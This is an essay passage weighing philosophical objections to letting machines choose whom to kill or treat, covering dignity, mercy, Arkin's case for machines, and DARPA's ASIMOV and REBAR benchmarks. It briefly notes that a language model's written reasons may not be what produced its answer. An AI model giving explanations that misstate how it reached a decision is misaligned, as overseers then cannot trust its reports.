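Philosophers with very different views accept the first premise. Even John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought that almost every rule of conduct needs exceptions. Written rules can also fail when their author forgets an ordinary case. The Center for Public Integrity gives the example of an Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that the car had not malfunctioned. Its programmers had designed it to look for pedestrians only in crosswalks, and she was crossing elsewhere.

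The second premise applies to a program that engineers write line by line, but not to a model that learns from examples. Nobody can write down the rules for recognising a friend's face, yet software trained on photographs recognises faces well. A model trained on thousands of medics' decisions might likewise learn an exception that no medic had put into words.

A defender can reply that a trained model still applies one fixed formula, however long, to every case. But then the first premise has to mean that no formula of any length could match good judgement, and the failure of short written rules doesn't show that.

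The philosopher Peter Asaro doubts that practice can teach a machine ethics. He told The New Republic that an AI can repeat a task such as chess billions of times, whereas people develop moral character over a lifetime, partly by learning from poor decisions. A chess program can also learn from whether it wins or loses. Neither a machine nor a human medic gets a comparable result after choosing between treating a prisoner and treating a comrade, so this difficulty affects people too.

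Learned models make errors of their own. The GPT-5 model, for example, tended to choose whichever patient came first in the prompt. These errors are a good reason to test a model, but not to reject one that passes.

### Acting for the right reasons

The other objection that Purves and colleagues raise would apply even to a machine that never chose the wrong target:

1. Anyone who kills in war should do so for the reasons that justify the killing, such as the threat the target poses to others.
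2. A machine cannot act for reasons.
3. So something is wrong with a killing that a machine chooses, even if a good soldier would have chosen the same target.

Purves and colleagues support the first premise by imagining a racist who joins a just war because he longs to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. He attacks only lawful targets, but most people would still object to sending him. A critic could reply that they object because his reasons are bad, whereas a machine has no reasons at all. Purves and colleagues therefore add a sociopath, who isn't moved by moral reasons. Many people would be uneasy about an army that recruited sociopaths as a policy, though probably in part because they fear sociopaths would commit crimes. That fear wouldn't apply to a machine as reliable as a careful soldier, and it is hard to say how much unease would remain without it.

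Training on examples does little to answer this objection. A model can learn to choose what good medics choose without caring about anything they care about. A language model can also give reasons for its choices, but the reasons it writes may not be what produced its answer. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes technical autonomy, which comes in degrees, from a stronger kind that philosophers connect with responsibility and personhood. Machines can gain much technical autonomy without any of the stronger kind.

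The second premise is still open to dispute. People who think a belief is just an internal state that guides behaviour in the right way could accept that some future model acts for reasons, but those who think reasons require consciousness will want much more evidence. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a good, generally intelligent machine would have to make its own moral judgements, and acknowledges that researchers have barely begun to work out how.

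Critics also point out that the commander has reasons, just as the person who fires a bullet does, and nobody minds that the bullet has none. Purves and colleagues answer that an autonomous weapon, unlike a bullet, chooses whom to kill. They accept the odd consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from children would face an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary mine. They would still call the smarter mine an improvement, because it would spare civilians. Their objection is *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against using the machine but other considerations can outweigh it. If soldiers on a mission would wrongly kill 20 civilians and a machine would wrongly kill 10, anyone who rejects the machine on this ground must think that acting for the right reasons is worth ten more civilian deaths.

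Purves and colleagues hope that their objection doesn't condemn civilian machines such as driverless cars. The treating machine also makes life-and-death choices, and has no more reasons for them than the striking machine. But the casualty who gets the seat benefits just as much whatever the reason for the choice, as a customer does when Hills's shopkeeper gives the right change without understanding why he should. The casualty who stays behind may complain that nobody weighed his claim, but his wound kills him, whereas the striking machine kills its target. Since killing someone needs a justification, it seems reasonable to ask that whoever chose the target had one in mind.

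### Dignity

Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, and Asaro both argued that killing people by a machine's decision violates their dignity. In outline:

1. People have a worth that forbids others to dispose of them like objects.
2. To respect that worth, anyone who decides to kill a person must grasp what killing takes away and consider whether it is necessary.
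3. A machine can only match sensor readings to a description of a target.
4. So an army that lets a machine decide to kill someone wrongs that person, even if the law allows the attack.

Critics of the dignity argument usually reply that killing people with shells or mines is no more respectful than killing them with autonomous weapons. An artillery crew that fires at map coordinates ten miles away doesn't know who is there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim, most deaths from shelling and bombing violate it too. A supporter can accept this, but the argument is then an objection to much of modern war, and not a special reason to ban autonomous weapons.

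Supporters have a better answer, which is that the artillery commander at least considered this target on this day, while a commander who releases the machine to strike for a week approves attacks on people who have not yet appeared. The difference is real, but it depends on how much the commander decides in advance. The argument would hardly apply to a weapon released for ten minutes against one tank formation, but it would count heavily against a minefield. It would also count against the 20-second reviews that Israeli officers described, although a person approved each of those strikes.

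Triage already reduces people to a few signs, such as whether they can walk. Few patients would feel insulted, because the sorting is meant to save as many of them as possible. A machine that sorted them by sensor readings wouldn't obviously respect them less. The worry about disrespect is more serious for expectant casualties, whom software might leave to die before anybody had looked at them. An army could send a person to each of them, even if that person couldn't save them.

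### Mercy and refusal

Mary Wareham, a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, argues that using machines to kill crosses a moral threshold because machines lack compassion, the Center for Public Integrity reports. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, also find it plausible that robots will lack empathy and other capacities that people need for moral decisions. One way to turn this into an argument is as follows:

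1. The law permits some killings that a decent person would not carry out, and commanders sometimes order killings that the law forbids.
2. Soldiers sometimes spare people they could lawfully kill, or refuse unlawful orders.
3. A machine would do neither.
4. So an army that replaces soldiers with machines removes a protection.

George Orwell described such a moment in the Spanish Civil War. He had a shot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't fire, because the man looked to him like a fellow creature. Nobody knows how common this is, since a soldier who holds fire seldom leaves a record of it. (Sparing someone who surrenders is a different matter. The law requires it, so the striking machine would have to recognise surrender to count as reliable at all.)

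Soldiers have also been far crueller than their orders or the law allowed. At My Lai in March 1968, American troops who had lost comrades to mines and booby traps murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and some fleeing villagers, told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and had the villagers flown out.

A reliable striking machine would not have taken revenge, so the villagers would not have needed Thompson as long as its commanders wanted them alive. When a commander orders a massacre, some soldiers may refuse, but a machine will carry out the order unless its software prevents it. Engineers could build in refusals. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) describes Athena AI, an Australian targeting aid designed to identify people and objects that forces may not attack. But whoever controls such software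 needs only a few technicians to switch the protection off, rather than the obedience of a whole unit. The mercy argument is therefore most persuasive when a government wants to commit atrocities, and least persuasive when soldiers behave worse than their orders.

Triage leaves less room for mercy, because whatever a medic gives one casualty she takes from another. If she gives an evacuation seat to a man because he begs for it, someone who would have gained more may die. But the ability to refuse an order matters just as much. A medic can disobey an order to leave all prisoners untreated, but a machine programmed with that rule would follow it.

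### The case for using machines

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A machine doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait to see whether an approaching man is armed. It feels no fear or anger, may combine information from more sensors than a person can follow, and could report crimes that comrades would hide. Arkin could point to a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Two West Point instructors who served in Iraq and Afghanistan told the Center for Public Integrity that soldiers can choose the wrong targets after close friends have died, whereas machines stay focused.

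If Arkin is right, armies may have a duty to use such machines:

1. Armies should fight in whichever feasible way wrongly kills the fewest people.
2. At some point, machines may wrongly kill fewer people than soldiers do.
3. Armies should then use the machines.

The rule of precautions already supports using autonomous weapons if they would kill fewer civilians. An army that kept using soldiers on principle would have to tell some families that it had turned down a weapon that would probably have spared their children. If the difference in deaths is large, none of the arguments from reasons, dignity or mercy is a good answer to those families.

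But the second premise needs evidence. Arkin himself wrote in *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) that serious ethical and societal concerns about these weapons remained unaddressed. The Pentagon figures put Maven well behind human analysts at identifying objects, so software has not always been more accurate than people.

A fair test would give soldiers and machines the same missions and the same information. It would let the soldiers use decision support, because the machine would replace soldiers who have it. To show with 95% confidence that a machine attacks the wrong person less than once in 1,000 attacks, testers would need about 3,000 realistic trials without an error, and the results become less useful if the enemy then changes tactics. Somebody independent would also have to establish who died, which armies often fail to do.

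Machines with a lower error rate than soldiers could still strike the wrong person more often if they made attacks cheaper and so more common. Soldiers who strike the wrong person in 2% of 1,000 attacks make 20 such errors, while a machine that errs in 1% of 5,000 attacks makes 50.

Evidence is easier to collect for medical machines than for weapons, at least on the factual part of their work, because hospitals record who survives. Nobody keeps comparable records of the people a weapon attacked.

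### Better by whose standard

In one ethics class at West Point, cadets program small robot tanks to burst balloons that represent enemy fighters and spare those that represent civilians. According to the Center for Public Integrity, some cadets made their tank turn away from any civilian it detected, which gave up the chance to hit the enemy. Others let theirs burst civilian balloons freely. Most people would reject the second kind of tank, but cadets could reasonably disagree about how cautious the first should be, and they couldn't settle that by counting burst balloons.

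Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, show how much can depend on the weights. They compare two invented scenarios for using an autonomous weapon. The first scores 15 for force protection (roughly, the military advantage of attacking) and 4 for proportionality. The second scores 8 and 10. They then use three formulas to calculate the weights from how the scores vary across simulated situations.

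| How the formula sets the weights | Force protection | Proportionality | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information in each attribute's variation | 54% | 46% | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Comparison with the other attribute | 50% | 50% | 9.50 | 9.00 |
| Distance from an expert's expectations | 7% | 93% | 4.77 | 9.86 |

The first scenario ranks highest whenever force protection gets more than about 46% of the weight. None of the formulas measures moral importance directly. For example, Akay and colleagues suggest giving casualties less weight if they stay high in every scenario, because they then do little to distinguish the options. A commander might instead conclude that every option is unacceptable. Akay and colleagues assume that people have already built moral importance into the scores, and conclude that human judgement should play a part in the weighting.

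### What ASIMOV set out to measure

The researchers' university, New South Wales, is one of seven contractors in a DARPA programme on this problem. DARPA's call for bids, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), asks for ways to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to perform it. The contractors break the Pentagon's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) down into things a simulator can record. The programme doesn't build weapons. According to The New Republic, DARPA asked for $5 million for 2024, with $22 million to follow in 2025.

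The call sets two main targets over two one-year phases. Coverage, the share of test situations that the benchmark can score, should reach 80% in the first phase and 95% in the second. Repeatability should reach 68% and then 95%, but DARPA defines it in two ways. One passage defines it as giving the same score when a situation changes slightly, which a benchmark could do by making the same mistake every time. Another defines it as giving the *correct* score, which someone has to know beforehand.

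The ASIMOV call lists "ground truth" among the benchmark's inputs. Two years earlier, DARPA's In the Moment solicitation had stated that difficult decisions have no ground truth. The two programmes can be partly reconciled, because ASIMOV covers only law, doctrine, rules of engagement and ethical standards that people can list. But its examples of what to measure include whether a weapon used proportional force, and commanders disagree about that.

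DARPA (2024) did not promise that its programme would succeed. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said that nobody knew whether the goal was possible and called the work "wildly aspirational". Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, told The New Republic that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. A well-documented failure would therefore be useful too.

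DARPA also promised that the work would be public, but the programme's page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, lists aims and no results. The most developed related work is *REBAR*, by Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026). They acknowledge DARPA funding without naming ASIMOV, but several of them work for Kitware, another ASIMOV contractor, and they use the same five principles.

Diller and colleagues divided the principles into 135 measurable items and tested a simulated drone in 215 set-ups. The drone had to find and report targets such as a mobile radar. It classified objects well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets near civilians, even in easy conditions. A test of task performance alone would have missed this problem. The researchers conclude that nobody should deploy the drone where civilians are likely to be present.

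The scores need careful reading. In Diller and colleagues' example, "ethical difficulty" is the lowest of the ratings for rain, fog, altitude and time of day, so a flight in the heaviest rain but no fog would rate only 10 out of 100. Failing an item can also raise the score. A drone that passes three items rated 30, 50 and 80 scores 30. If it fails the item rated 30, that item drops out and the score rises to 50, while a separate confidence figure falls from 100% to 67%.

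The benchmark checks whether the drone obeys a rule about bystanders, a question that has a right answer once somebody has set the rule. It doesn't test whether destroying a radar is worth two bystanders' lives.

### Killing and failing to save

Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save someone. When a machine strikes by mistake, it kills a person who would otherwise have lived, whereas a mistake in treatment leaves a casualty to die of a wound that somebody else inflicted. The mistaken strike is worse, but it would be just as bad if a soldier had chosen the target, so the distinction doesn't by itself favour a person over an equally reliable machine. It matters because it strengthens the demand that whoever kills should have the right reasons.

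The two machines also differ in what happens when they aren't allowed to choose. An army can usually hold fire, and the people the striking machine would have attacked then live. If the helicopter's seat stays empty, a casualty who could have had it is more likely to die. If an army forbids the treating machine to choose and its only medic is dead, a casualty the software would have saved may die.

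These differences don't perfectly separate weapons from medicine. People can also die because a weapon holds fire, for example when the target is a gun crew about to shell a town. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles kills nobody when it works properly, so the arguments from reasons and dignity hardly apply to it. A medical machine that took a ventilator from one patient to give it to another would come much closer to killing than one that assigned an unused ventilator.

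### Being treated by someone

Patients may care who treats them as well as whether they survive. A frightened man wants somebody to notice that he is in pain, listen to him and explain what will happen next. That is a good reason to keep people at the bedside, but a weaker reason to have a person decide who gets the seat, since a medic can still comfort a casualty whom the software ranked second.

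Some patients will also want a person to consider their case, even if that somewhat lowers their chance of survival. Suppose a soldier would have a 70% chance of survival if a medic decided who got the seat and 75% if software did. He might reasonably prefer the medic. An army could ask its soldiers for their preferences before deployment, but one soldier's preference couldn't settle the matter, because whoever decides for him also decides for the other casualty.

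No army asks the people it attacks whether they would rather have a soldier or a machine select them as targets. It can't ask an enemy prisoner in advance who should make decisions about his medical treatment either, but unlike the target of a strike, he has a reason to accept a machine. The machine might save him, and if its developers have made it disregard which side a patient is on, it will treat his claim to care more fairly than a medic who puts comrades first.
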